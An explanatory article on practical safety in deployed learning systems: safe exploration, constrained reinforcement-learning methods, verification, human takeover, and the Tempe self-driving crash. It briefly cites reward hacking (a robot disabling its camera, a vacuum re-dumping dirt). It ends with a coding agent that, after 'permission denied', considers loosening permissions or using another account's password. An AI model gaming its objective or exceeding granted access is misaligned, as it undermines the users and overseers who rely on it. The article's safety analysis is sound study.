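# Practical safety problems in deployed learning systems: exploration, verification and human takeover

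## What are the practical safety problems of deployed learning systems?

A learning system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such systems now drive cars, pick goods in warehouses and clean a few homes. Others are AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps by taking actions such as running commands on a live computer. Nobody wrote down what these systems should do in each situation, so people can't look it up in the program.

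Deployed learning systems pose three practical safety problems. A system that learns by trial and error can do serious damage while it is learning. An engineer who wants to predict its behavior has no list of rules to inspect. And when the system reaches its limits, a person has to take control, perhaps within seconds and after hours in which nothing needed attention.

### How a machine learns by trial

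The usual example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is an imaginary robot that cleans up messes in an office with ordinary cleaning tools. The example is simple, but it can be used to explain all the basic terms.

At any moment the robot is in some state, which includes where it stands, what its camera shows and what it is holding. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that turns camera images into movements. After each action the robot receives a reward, a single number. A designer might award one point for every stain that disappears. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error, making actions that lead to more reward more likely. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner's only objective is to maximise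 the total reward it receives. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Anything the designer leaves out of $r_t$, such as the state of the furniture, does not count.

Suppose a cleaning robot has found that long strokes with a damp mop clean a floor tolerably well. If it always cleans that way, it will never discover whether short strokes or a different fluid work better. To find out, it has to explore, which means taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes two simple methods. Under the ε-greedy rule, the robot takes the action it currently rates best with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one at random. Boltzmann exploration gives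 each action a probability proportional to $\exp(\hat{R}/\tau)$, where $\hat{R}$ is the reward the robot expects from it. The "temperature" τ controls how much the robot explores. At high τ, it chooses almost evenly among all available actions.

The ε-greedy rule keeps the robot trying every action in every state, which helps it learn but is dangerous in an office. One of those actions is putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet, which Amodei and colleagues give as an example of an exploratory move with very bad repercussions. Boltzmann exploration helps only if something in the robot's experience has already lowered its estimate of the value of putting the mop in an outlet. Some methods treat untried actions as promising until experience proves otherwise, which gives the robot a positive reason to try the outlet.

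The chance of a rare disaster also grows with the number of random choices a system makes. A robot that chooses one action a second with ε = 0.1 makes about 360 random choices an hour. If one random choice in 10,000 did irreversible damage (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such event in twenty hours of work would be $1-(1-0.0001)^{7200}$, or about 51%.

Safe exploration means exploring while keeping the chance of serious or irreversible harm within a set limit. This is difficult because a robot explores to learn what its actions will do, but it must already know something about their effects to explore safely.

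A robot that never explores can still go wrong if the situations it meets in use differ from those it was trained or tested on, a problem called distribution shift. Amodei and colleagues observe that most machine learning systems are sure to perform well only if the training situations and those in use have identical distributions, which is rare and hard to check. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors may bring harsh cleaning materials into an office, or wash a pet with soap if it has never seen one before.

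A system that performs poorly here may also be overconfident. The paper reports first-hand experience with speech recognition systems that were trained on clean recordings and did badly on noisy ones, yet were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. It therefore requires that a system facing $p^*$ often perform well and also detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A safety check that is itself a trained model, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, can also be wrong with high confidence.

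### What deployment changes

In a video game, the worst an exploring program can do is lose some points before the game restarts. Learning from a mistake requires another attempt, and outside the game there may not be one. Amodei and colleagues mention robot helicopters that fly into the ground and machines that get stuck in states they cannot leave. Exploration can also harm bystanders, who never agreed to take part in the training.

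The office robot of 2016 was fictional, but in the summer of 2026 a San Francisco company, Tau Robotics, began to hire out real humanoid cleaners at 30 dollars an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Technicians in virtual-reality goggles supervise the robots remotely and step in when one gets stuck. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, warned that such machines are heavy, can fall over, and may thrash and hit somebody as they try to get up. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said of the robot's abilities that "we are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are."

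Customers get a cheap cleaning in exchange for the use of their home as a training ground, according to MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026). For now, these robots learn by imitating people, and people direct much of what they do, so they aren't trying actions at random in customers' kitchens. But a machine no longer finishes its training before it goes to work.

Robots can also continue reinforcement learning after deployment. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fleet of 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The robots worked on their own with occasional human interventions. A central learner combined their experience with older data to improve one shared policy, and updated versions went back to the fleet. The average success rate reached 95%. The reward was 1 for an attempt that ended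 in success and 0 for any other. A robot that merely fails to make the tea therefore gets the same reward as one that smashes the teapot, so protection against such damage has to come from something other than the reward, for instance the person who intervenes.

Wang and colleagues justify learning in the field by arguing that "real-world deployment is not a fixed test distribution." New objects, users and rare failures keep appearing. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a March 2026 review of robot capabilities, contrasts a factory, which its owner can design around the robot and keep stable, with a home, where people buy new pans and move the furniture. According to Epoch AI's interviews with roboticists, reliability is above 99% for picking and unloading goods in warehouses. Among household tasks, only laundry folding and tidying had shown both reasonable reliability and transfer to unfamiliar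 homes.

Small errors also lead to larger ones. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lists compounding errors among the main threats to deployed robots, along with distribution shift and open-ended variety. For example, a slightly inaccurate grip leaves a cup at an angle the robot rarely saw in training. This makes its next movement a little worse, and within a few steps the robot is in a situation its training data didn't cover.

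### How the problems got onto a research list

Engineers worried about the safety of automatic machines long before learning systems were deployed. Two documents from the mid-2010s set out the concerns about learning systems as a list of research problems.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an article that AI Magazine had first printed in 2015, drew on a conference held that year and formed the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Its near-term part covers economics, law and ethics as well as engineering. For the engineering it sorts the ways in which a system can fail to behave as intended under four headings, each with its own question:

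- Verification: does the system provably have the formal properties its builders wanted? ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity: could it meet every formal requirement and still behave badly? ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security: can an unauthorised person manipulate it?
- Control: can people keep meaningful control once it is running? ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

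Verification and validity are easy to confuse. The article distinguishes them by noting that a proof about a machine has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ." A machine with a flawless proof can still be harmful if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. The article's example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can catch that mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to check ψ.

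Russell and colleagues named automated vehicles as a test-bed for studying control. A car that drives itself most of the time needs a procedure for handing control to a person. Wherever people and machines divide a task, designers must likewise decide when control should change hands and which decisions most deserve a person's attention.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, followed in June 2016. It narrows the subject to accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". In such an accident, the designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the system built for it does something harmful that nobody expected. The paper sorts five problems by where the design went wrong.

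If the designer wrote down the wrong objective, the result may be negative side effects (the robot knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster) or reward hacking (the robot, rewarded for an office free of messes, disables its own camera so that it finds none). If the objective is right but impractical to consult often, the problem is scalable oversight. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray telephones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. If the objective is right but the learning process is at fault, the problems are safe exploration and robustness to distribution shift. Olah (2016) called all five "minor issues today" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post announcing the paper. That was a fair description in 2016, when few learning systems acted on the world without a person in between. The paper predicted that reinforcement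 learning, more complex surroundings and growing autonomy would make the problems worse.

Accidents differ from misuse, in which someone intends harm. A burglar who sends a cleaning robot to unlock a door is misusing it. Amodei and colleagues set aside such cases, along with attacks on the system itself, such as a stranger fooling the robot's camera. A later survey, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), also separates accidents from misalignment, which it defines as systems knowingly acting against their developers' intent. Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition of accidents is broader because it includes harm from a badly chosen objective, whether or not the system knows it is acting against that intent. Accidents and misuse need different remedies, since passwords and prosecution can deter a burglar but can't correct harmful behavior that a robot learned in training.

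### One robot, three failures

Safe exploration comes from the 2016 list, and verification and control come from the 2015 one. The three are connected in a working machine. Exploration creates a risk, and verification is meant to bound that risk before anyone gets hurt. Takeover, in which a person takes control from the machine, is the fallback when safe exploration and verification both fall short. The cleaning robot can fail at each of these stages.

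Suppose a cleaning robot's owner lets it keep learning at night. It has mopped open floor a thousand times but has never mopped the strip along the wall, where the dirt is thickest and the reward for removing it is highest. It tries mopping the strip, which includes an electrical outlet. Every step was sensible by the robot's own estimates, but they did not account for electricity. The owner could have had it ask a person before each experiment, but a robot may run too many experiments, or run them too fast, for anyone to judge.

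The owner now wants a guarantee before the robot moves to another building. Formal verification would provide a mathematical proof that the system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. For example, engineers might prove that if everything in the room is furniture, rubbish or a person, the robot puts cleaning fluid only on floors and tables. If somebody then brings a dog to work, the proof is still correct, but its assumption is false in this office, and the robot could put cleaning fluid on the dog. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues also thought formal verification was often infeasible for modern machine learning. The alternative is testing, which covers only the situations that somebody thought to try and would miss this problem if nobody had tried a dog.

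The remaining safeguard is a person with a stop button, who has to be watching, notice that something is wrong, and act before the bucket tips. Even then, stopping can itself cause harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box. Tau's technicians can put a robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. This is a reasonable default in an empty kitchen, but a worse one when the robot is holding a full bucket or a small child is at its feet.

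Exploration, verification and human takeover all failed on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman on a public road in Tempe, Arizona. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) treats the road test as a case of exploration, since the company was sending cars out among the public to collect data for building its driving system. This stretches the term, because the car was not picking actions at random, but it was running an unproven policy among people who had not volunteered. The software did not identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator, whose job was to catch such failures, had been looking at a mobile phone. Managers could also review how operators behaved and warn them, but they rarely did so, and the US National Transportation Safety Board faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture".

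Raji and Dobbe conclude that the 2016 list wrongly attributes accidents to technical design, when the safeguards in Tempe existed and people neglected them. Their argument rests on a handful of incidents, and the technical problems still matter. If the software had recognised the pedestrian, her life would not have depended on the operator's attention. But their argument counts against treating human takeover as a feature that an engineer can add at the end, because takeover in that car relied on an operator with a dull job and a company that seldom checked whether the operator was doing it.

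## How can a system learn by trial and error without causing a disaster?

A robot that makes ten decisions a second, and makes one in a hundred of them at random, takes 8,640 random actions a day. If one random action in 100,000 is catastrophic, the robot causes a disaster about every 12 days. Cutting the random share to one in a thousand stretches this to nearly four months, but the robot then needs ten times as long to explore as much. A company that runs 100 of these slower-learning robots still has a disaster about every 28 hours.

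An engineer also cannot safely find out how dangerous the random actions are by counting disasters. To be 95% confident that fewer than one random action in 100,000 is catastrophic, the engineer would need about 300,000 random actions with no disaster. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the robot causes three disasters on average while collecting that evidence, so information about rare dangers has to come from another source.

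### What researchers proposed in 2016

The usual source of such information is the designer. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a hard-coded rule: whenever it comes too close to the ground, the rule overrides the learned policy and spins the propellers to gain height. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. For a system that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, nobody can write the full list. The paper therefore lists six more general routes:

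- Change what training optimises. Instead of the average total reward, the learner can maximise the worst case, pay a penalty for variance, or keep the probability of a very bad outcome small.
- Start from demonstrations. A learner that copies an expert has less to discover, and it can limit how far it strays from the expert's behaviour.
- Explore in simulation. The learner makes its mistakes in a simulator and behaves more cautiously in the real world. Some real exploration remains, because no simulator captures everything.
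- Explore inside a region where even the worst action does limited harm. A quadcopter high above the ground can try anything, since a person or another controller has time to rescue it.
- Let a trusted policy set the limits. The learner may take any action from which the trusted policy could still recover, so it may dive as long as it can pull out in time.
- Ask a person before a risky action, which requires the learner to judge which actions are risky and to find something safe to do while it waits.

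In 2016, nobody had yet tried the risk-sensitive training methods with deep neural networks, and the paper suggested several of the other approaches as research directions. Most work since then has used a single mathematical formulation of the problem.

### A budget for harm

That form is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action. The constrained version adds a safety cost $c$, a number charged for harmful outcomes, and a budget $d$. The learner looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

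$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward and $J_c$ the expected total cost, usually with later steps discounted. A designer might charge 1 for each collision, or an amount that grows as the robot moves deeper into a forbidden zone. Without a separate budget, the designer has to subtract harm from the reward and guess in advance how many clean floors a broken vase is worth. With one, the designer states how much harm is tolerable and training works out the exchange rate.

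Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route through a busy lobby, with reward 10 and expected cost 0.2, or a slow route around the building, with reward 6 and cost 0. Its expected cost must stay within a budget of 0.05. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $0.2p$, so $p$ can be at most 0.25. The best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 7.

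The same answer comes from putting a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost above the budget:

$$L(p, \lambda) = 6 + 4p - \lambda(0.2p - 0.05).$$

The fast route brings 4 more reward and 0.2 more cost, so the two routes are equally attractive when $\lambda = 4/0.2 = 20$. Below 20 the robot does best by always taking the fast route, and above 20 by never taking it. The multiplier is also the rate at which reward increases as the budget $d$ is raised, so raising $d$ by 0.01 allows 0.2 more reward.

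Suppose the limit applies to collisions with people. The optimal policy then hits somebody on an average of one trip in 20, exactly the 5% allowed, but every trip through the lobby carries a 20% risk. If the 5% limit applied to each trip separately, the robot couldn't take the fast route and would earn 6. A limit at every step of every trip is stricter still, because the robot can't make up for a dangerous moment with a safe one later. An average also treats a scratch that does 1 unit of harm on every tenth trip as equal to a catastrophe that does 1,000 units on one trip in 10,000.

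Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that average budgets suit "soft" constraints, such as battery use or wear and tear, and don't suit collisions near people, where there is no acceptable positive amount. Their "hard" version requires that the probability of ever incurring any cost be zero:

$$\Pr\left[\exists t : c(s_t) > 0\right] = 0.$$

The condition $J_c(\pi) \le d$ applies only to the policy that training ends with, so a robot could hit a thousand people while learning that the lobby is dangerous and still satisfy the condition by then settling on the right mix of routes. Safe exploration requires $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for the policy $\pi_n$ used in every episode $n$, including the first. The crux, according to Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, is that a learner may perform poorly for a while but must be safe throughout.

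A paper that calls a policy "safe" can mean that its average penalty for unsafe behavior is low after training, or that it never violated a safety constraint, even during training. Four families of methods aim for different points in this range.

### Raising the price of harm

Lagrangian methods let the learner explore freely and adjust the price of harm until its behaviour fits the budget. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

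$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_{t-1}) - d),$$

with $\lambda$ never allowed below zero. These methods need very little beforehand. Someone has to supply a cost signal and a budget, but nobody needs a model of the robot or its surroundings.

The delivery robot shows how this affects safety during training. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\alpha = 1$, and the robot finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ in each round. At first it always takes the fast route, with a collision rate of 0.2. This is 0.15 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.15 a round and takes 134 rounds to pass 20. In each of those rounds, the robot hits people at four times the permitted rate. It then switches to the slow route, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 a round, and the robot soon returns to the fast route through the lobby. It keeps alternating, with roughly one round on the fast route for every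 three on the slow one, which gives the right mix on average over the long run but not in any single round.

Neural networks change more gradually than this, but they do oscillate. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the update adds up past violations, so it responds late and overshoots. A fix from 2020 makes the multiplier also depend on the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. Zhang and colleagues go further by estimating and cancelling the disturbances that affect the cost. In simulated benchmarks, this cut the rate of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. Their method also gradually tightens the budget from the robot's initial cost down to $d$. This smooths training, but by permitting violations early on, when the policy is at its worst.

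Constrained policy optimisation, a method from 2017, instead restricts each change to the policy. In the simplified form given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm chooses the change $\Delta\theta$ in the network's weights that solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^{T}\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^{T}\Delta\theta + J_c(\pi_{\text{old}}) - d \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{T} H \Delta\theta \le \delta.$$

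Here $g$ estimates how the reward changes with the weights, $b$ does the same for the cost, and $H$ measures how much the policy's behaviour changes. The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The second keeps the step small enough for straight-line predictions to be roughly right. But $g$ and $b$ come from a finite sample of experience, so the constraint holds only approximately. If the policy is already over the limit and no small step would bring it back, the algorithm ignores the reward and reduces the cost until the policy is within the limit again.

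Researchers compare such methods on benchmarks, or standard sets of simulated tasks. Amodei and colleagues asked for a suite of toy environments with harmful pitfalls that a careful learner could predict. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, simulated robots steer towards goals among hazards. Safety-Gymnasium extended it in 2023. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved this kind of benchmark onto graphics processors in *CRAX*. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one chip and would have taken nearly a year on the older software. They trained seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps each, and called a final policy safe if its average safety penalty per episode stayed under 25.

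PPO-Lagrangian, which attaches a multiplier to a common reinforcement learning algorithm, met the cost limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but earned the highest reward among the safe policies in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty progressively, earned the highest reward in eight but met the limit in only 17. Plain PPO, which ignores costs, met the limit in three. Lowering PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 15 reduced its reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

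Those figures describe finished policies. For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also added up how far the cost exceeded the budget during training. In one easy-level task, a humanoid has to run without breaking a speed limit. All four methods satisfied the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier, and P3O's overshoot averaged more than the whole budget. In two navigation tasks, every method committed noticeable violations because the learner "must first discover which behaviors are unsafe before it can avoid them," as is generally true of this family of methods.

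With camera input, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, and on the other three the methods earned less reward and had more trouble staying within budget. Results are also uneven outside robotics. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested safe-learning algorithms on nine planning and scheduling problems of the kind found in energy and manufacturing, and found that the algorithms could handle some of the problems but not others.

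Wagner and colleagues looked at what happens when the budget is zero. They trained existing methods and their own, SB-TRPO, on the hardest level of several Safety-Gymnasium tasks. These are the results for a simple robot that has to reach a series of goals:

| Method | Episodes with no violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 86% | −1.5 |
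| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 |

When the violation budget is zero, the multiplier can never fall, so a Lagrangian method that starts with a low multiplier may stay unsafe for a long time, and one that reaches a high multiplier stays overly cautious. Constrained policy optimisation spends much of its training in recovery, where it ignores reward. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the largest available reduction in violations (75% in these experiments), leaving the rest of the step to improve reward. It has the best balance of reward and safety in the table, but nearly a third of its episodes still contain a violation. Wagner and colleagues assume training happens in simulation, where violations hurt nobody, and recommend additional safeguards once the policy is in use.

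These methods are less suited to rare disasters than the benchmarks suggest. Tomilin and colleagues judge each final policy on 128 episodes, which is reasonable when unsafe events are frequent. But a disaster that occurs in one episode in 10,000 would be missing from about 99% of 128-episode samples. A multiplier updated from batches of that size can't adjust for the disaster until it happens.

### Widening a region known to be safe

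A method that starts inside a safe region and extends it only as far as the evidence allows can avoid violations from the first step. Researchers have mostly built such methods on Gaussian processes, beginning with the SafeOpt algorithm in 2015. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a best estimate and a margin of error at every point. The margin is narrow near measured points and widens with distance.

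Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a rover on Mars. The rover knows its map as a grid of cells but doesn't know how steep each cell is. A cell is safe if its safety value $g(s)$ is at least some threshold $h$. The rover starts from a few cells that are known to be safe, and it also has a limit $L$ on how fast $g$ can change with distance. From its measurements it computes a lower bound $l(s')$ on the safety of each cell $s'$. It may then certify another cell $s$ if

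$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert \ge h.$$

Suppose the slope limit is 29 degrees, a steepness of about 0.55, and steepness can change by at most 0.08 per cell. If the rover has established that a cell's steepness is no more than 0.40, a cell next to it can't exceed 0.48 and is safe. A cell two steps away could reach 0.56, so the rover has to wait for more evidence before entering it.

The rover could get stranded even in a safe cell, so the algorithm keeps only the cells that the rover can reach from the already certified region and return from. The rover then drives to whichever certified cell on the edge of that region has the most uncertain safety, takes a measurement, updates its bounds and repeats. Once the remaining uncertainty is small enough, the rover stops mapping and collects reward inside the certified region.

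The guarantee is much stronger than a budget on average cost. In these experiments, the rover has at least a 95% probability of never entering an unsafe cell during the whole run, including training. The guarantee requires knowing in advance a safe starting area, the limit $L$, the size of the measurement noise, and exactly where each move will take the rover. The last assumption fails if the rover's wheels slip.

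Murali and colleagues tested this in simulation, on a 40 by 40 grid of real Martian terrain in which a sixth of the cells were too steep. Their algorithm replaces the Gaussian process with a local weighted average, because the computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. It finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without entering an unsafe cell, while the Gaussian-process method they compared it with took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe cell once. That method also has a safety proof, but the proof depends on settings that match the terrain, and on real terrain someone has to estimate those settings.

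For most robots, the uncertainty is in how the machine itself will respond. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a growing safe set to whole policies. Its algorithm draws candidate models of the robot's dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays below a slightly tightened limit in every model. With enough candidates, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, and the tightening covers the remaining difference. Data from each episode rules out some of the candidates' predictions, so more policies become acceptable. The algorithm also requires each policy to pass through states where the models are still uncertain, unless the policy with the highest reward already does so.

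In two simulated pendulum swing-up tasks, this method kept the expected cost within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked policies only against the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. The average model is a single estimate, so a policy that is safe under it can be dangerous if the estimate is slightly off.

Vignola and colleagues also let a small remote-controlled race car learn to drive around a barrier of tyres, making 60 decisions a second, with a limit on the kinetic energy it could lose in collisions. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout. But the safety theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because the car used a group of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. The experiment also had only three training runs. On the CRAX tasks, three runs left an average margin of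 error of about 40% of the score, and the runs sometimes agreed by chance.

Growing a safe set also has a built-in limit, because the learner cannot reach a safe region, however good, that is cut off by unsafe ones. The optimality result of Vignola and colleagues therefore covers only policies that the learner can reach by a continuous path of safe ones.

### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter sits between the learned policy and the motors. It checks each action the policy proposes and substitutes a safe action if the check fails. The helicopter that climbs whenever it gets too low has a simple safety filter. More general filters work in one of three ways.

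A shield relies on a model with a limited number of states. Before the robot starts, an algorithm works out which actions in each state leave the robot able to avoid every forbidden state from then on, and the shield blocks the rest.

A control barrier function is a formula $h(x)$ that is positive or zero wherever the robot is safe. The filter allows an action only if $h$ doesn't shrink too fast, for example if $h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(x_t)$ for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the distance to a wall and $\kappa$ is 0.2, a robot one metre away must still be at least 0.8 metres away after one step and 0.64 metres after two, so it can get close to the wall but never reach it.

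A predictive filter simulates the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre. A robot that moves at 2 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop. If the proposed action would leave the robot moving at that speed 0.9 metres from a person, the filter brakes immediately instead.

All three need a definition of the forbidden states and a model that predicts the next state accurately, or at least with a known margin of error. With both, they prevent violations at every step, including the first steps of training, when the policy is hardly better than random. A helicopter's height above the ground is easy to predict, but a toddler's behavior near a cleaning robot is not. Wagner and colleagues note that shielding can also be costly.

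*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares overriding unsafe actions with penalising them. On simulated control tasks, one learner had a filter that replaced any action predicted to be unsafe one step ahead, while another received a Lagrangian penalty based on the same prediction. The filtered learner committed no hard violations. The penalised learner's violation rate on a simulated quadrotor was up to 35.4% at its best point in training and reached 59% in its final version. On the pendulum, its final rate was 43% with a spread of 49 points, so the penalty worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

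The filter had no violations because its design rules them out whenever its prediction is right. The experiment therefore doesn't test how the filter would do on a real quadrotor in a gust of wind, where the prediction could be wrong. It does show how much less safe a penalty is than a filter, even when both use the same information. The filtered learner was also better at its task, which was to control the machine with as few updates as possible. It could use long intervals between updates, whereas the penalised learner had to use shorter ones as a precaution.

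Filters can prevent a policy from learning which actions are dangerous. If the training data pair the action the policy proposed with the outcome the filter produced, dangerous proposals look harmless. Training then does not discourage them, and the policy may be unsafe if someone removes the filter or runs the policy on a machine without one.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

SOOPER, a method from Wendl and colleagues, addresses this problem by making the learner account for what it loses with each rescue. It starts from a cautious policy that is safe but slow, perhaps one trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The robot explores with a new policy and switches to the cautious one whenever it might otherwise exceed its safety budget.

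Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost that the robot has run up so far in the episode, $c_{<t}$, to a pessimistic estimate $Q$ of the future cost if the robot takes this action and then follows the cautious policy to the end. The new policy's action goes ahead only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

The estimate $Q$ includes a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty about what the action will do. Suppose the delivery robot has used 0.01 of its 0.05 budget. In a familiar corridor, the expected cost of making the next turn and then finishing cautiously is 0.02, and the penalty is 0.01. The total is 0.04, so the robot makes the turn. In an unfamiliar corridor, the penalty is 0.03, which raises the total to 0.06, so the cautious policy takes over. Because the check comes before the action, the cautious policy can still keep the robot within budget.

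The new policy trains in a learned simulation of the robot and its surroundings. A simulated episode ends when the check would fail, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would earn from there. The learner therefore avoids falling back on the cautious policy whenever it can safely do better. A bonus rewards it for reaching situations where the model is uncertain. As real data make the model more accurate, the uncertainty penalty shrinks and the robot needs the fallback less often. The design combines three of the 2016 proposals: a trusted policy, simulated exploration, and a start from demonstrations or other earlier data.

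Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. They also prove that its total shortfall against the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so performance during learning isn't arbitrarily bad. They assume that the cautious policy meets the budget under every model consistent with the initial data, that the dynamics are smooth to a known degree, and that random disturbances follow a bell curve. The guarantee covers only expected cost per episode, and they list limits on particular states as future work.

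In simulation, the cautious policies were trained under deliberately altered physics, and each method then continued learning under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning on all five tasks, and no competing method that also stayed within budget clearly beat it. It also stayed within budget on a cart-and-pole task with camera images, but there it started from a vision network already trained on the task.

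They then put it on a real race car, again at 60 decisions a second, with three tyres between the car and its goal. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car stayed within its safety limit throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the policy it started from. Because a real car has delays and noise that no simulator reproduces exactly, this is good evidence that safe exploration can work outside a simulation.

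The race car is also a small one on a laboratory floor, tracked by motion-capture cameras, and its task restarts after every attempt. Both race-car studies come from ETH Zurich, and both list learning without such resets as an open problem. A robot in a warehouse or a kitchen has no one to return it to the start. The 16-robot fleet described earlier is closer to commercial use, but its reward did not penalize damage.

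### Doesn't every guarantee assume that someone already knows the danger?

Each of these methods depends on prior knowledge about safety. A Lagrangian method needs a cost signal that registers the harm, the rover needs safe ground to start from, a filter needs a model and a list of forbidden states, and SOOPER needs a policy that is already safe. Vignola and colleagues state that safety is "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge. A critic could conclude that these methods work only when the safety problem has already been solved.

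No method can guarantee safety without some assumptions about the environment. Two buildings might look identical to a robot until it goes through a certain door, which opens onto a staircase in only one of them. If the robot ever tries the door, it will fall down the stairs in that building, but if it never does, it may miss the best route in the other. Methods therefore have to be judged on how much someone must know beforehand and whether anyone plausibly knows it.

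The results are better than the objection suggests, because knowing one safe way to do a task takes much less knowledge than knowing a good way. The race car's simulator produced only a mediocre driving policy, and learning on the real car doubled its reward. The rover needs a few cells known to be safe and a limit on how quickly the ground gets steeper, and from these it can certify ground that nobody has inspected. When the designers don't know enough, the robot can sometimes learn more by asking a mentor, if it can tell when to ask.

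The objection has more force against two kinds of knowledge. One is the list of harms. If the cleaning robot's cost function counts collisions and spills but not electricity, then mopping an electrical outlet has a cost of zero, and all four families permit it. A better algorithm doesn't help, because it still only keeps to the stated budget. Amodei and colleagues saw the same difficulty in hard-coding, where the incomplete list is one of forbidden actions rather than costs. A cost function does cover more than a list of rules, since "any contact above a certain force" includes many accidents that nobody thought of individually.

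The theorems for both race-car methods also assume a known bound $B$ on how complicated the robot's true dynamics can be, in a technical sense that no instrument measures. If the designer sets $B$ too low, the margins of error are too narrow, and the robot can exceed its budget even though every check passes. Setting $B$ too high means that no policy passes the checks, so the robot never leaves its starting behaviour. Vignola and colleagues suggest taking the initial model from a simulator or recorded data and using $B$ to cover the mismatch with reality. This is sensible, but the designer has to estimate the size of the mismatch, which can change when the tyres wear down or the floor becomes more slippery.

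## What happens when AI agents try things out on live computer systems?

Unlike robots, which mostly explore to learn, an AI agent explores to get a job done, and it is not trained while it works. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop behind a coding agent. The language model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a request to another program. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. If a step fails, the agent guesses at the cause, acts on the guess and reads the result.

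Suppose a user asks an agent to restart a web service, and the attempt fails with the message "permission denied". The agent could read the service's configuration, loosen the permissions on a file, or look for another account's password. All three are experiments that might get the service running, but reading the configuration changes nothing, while loosening permissions changes the system and using another account's password goes beyond what the user allowed.

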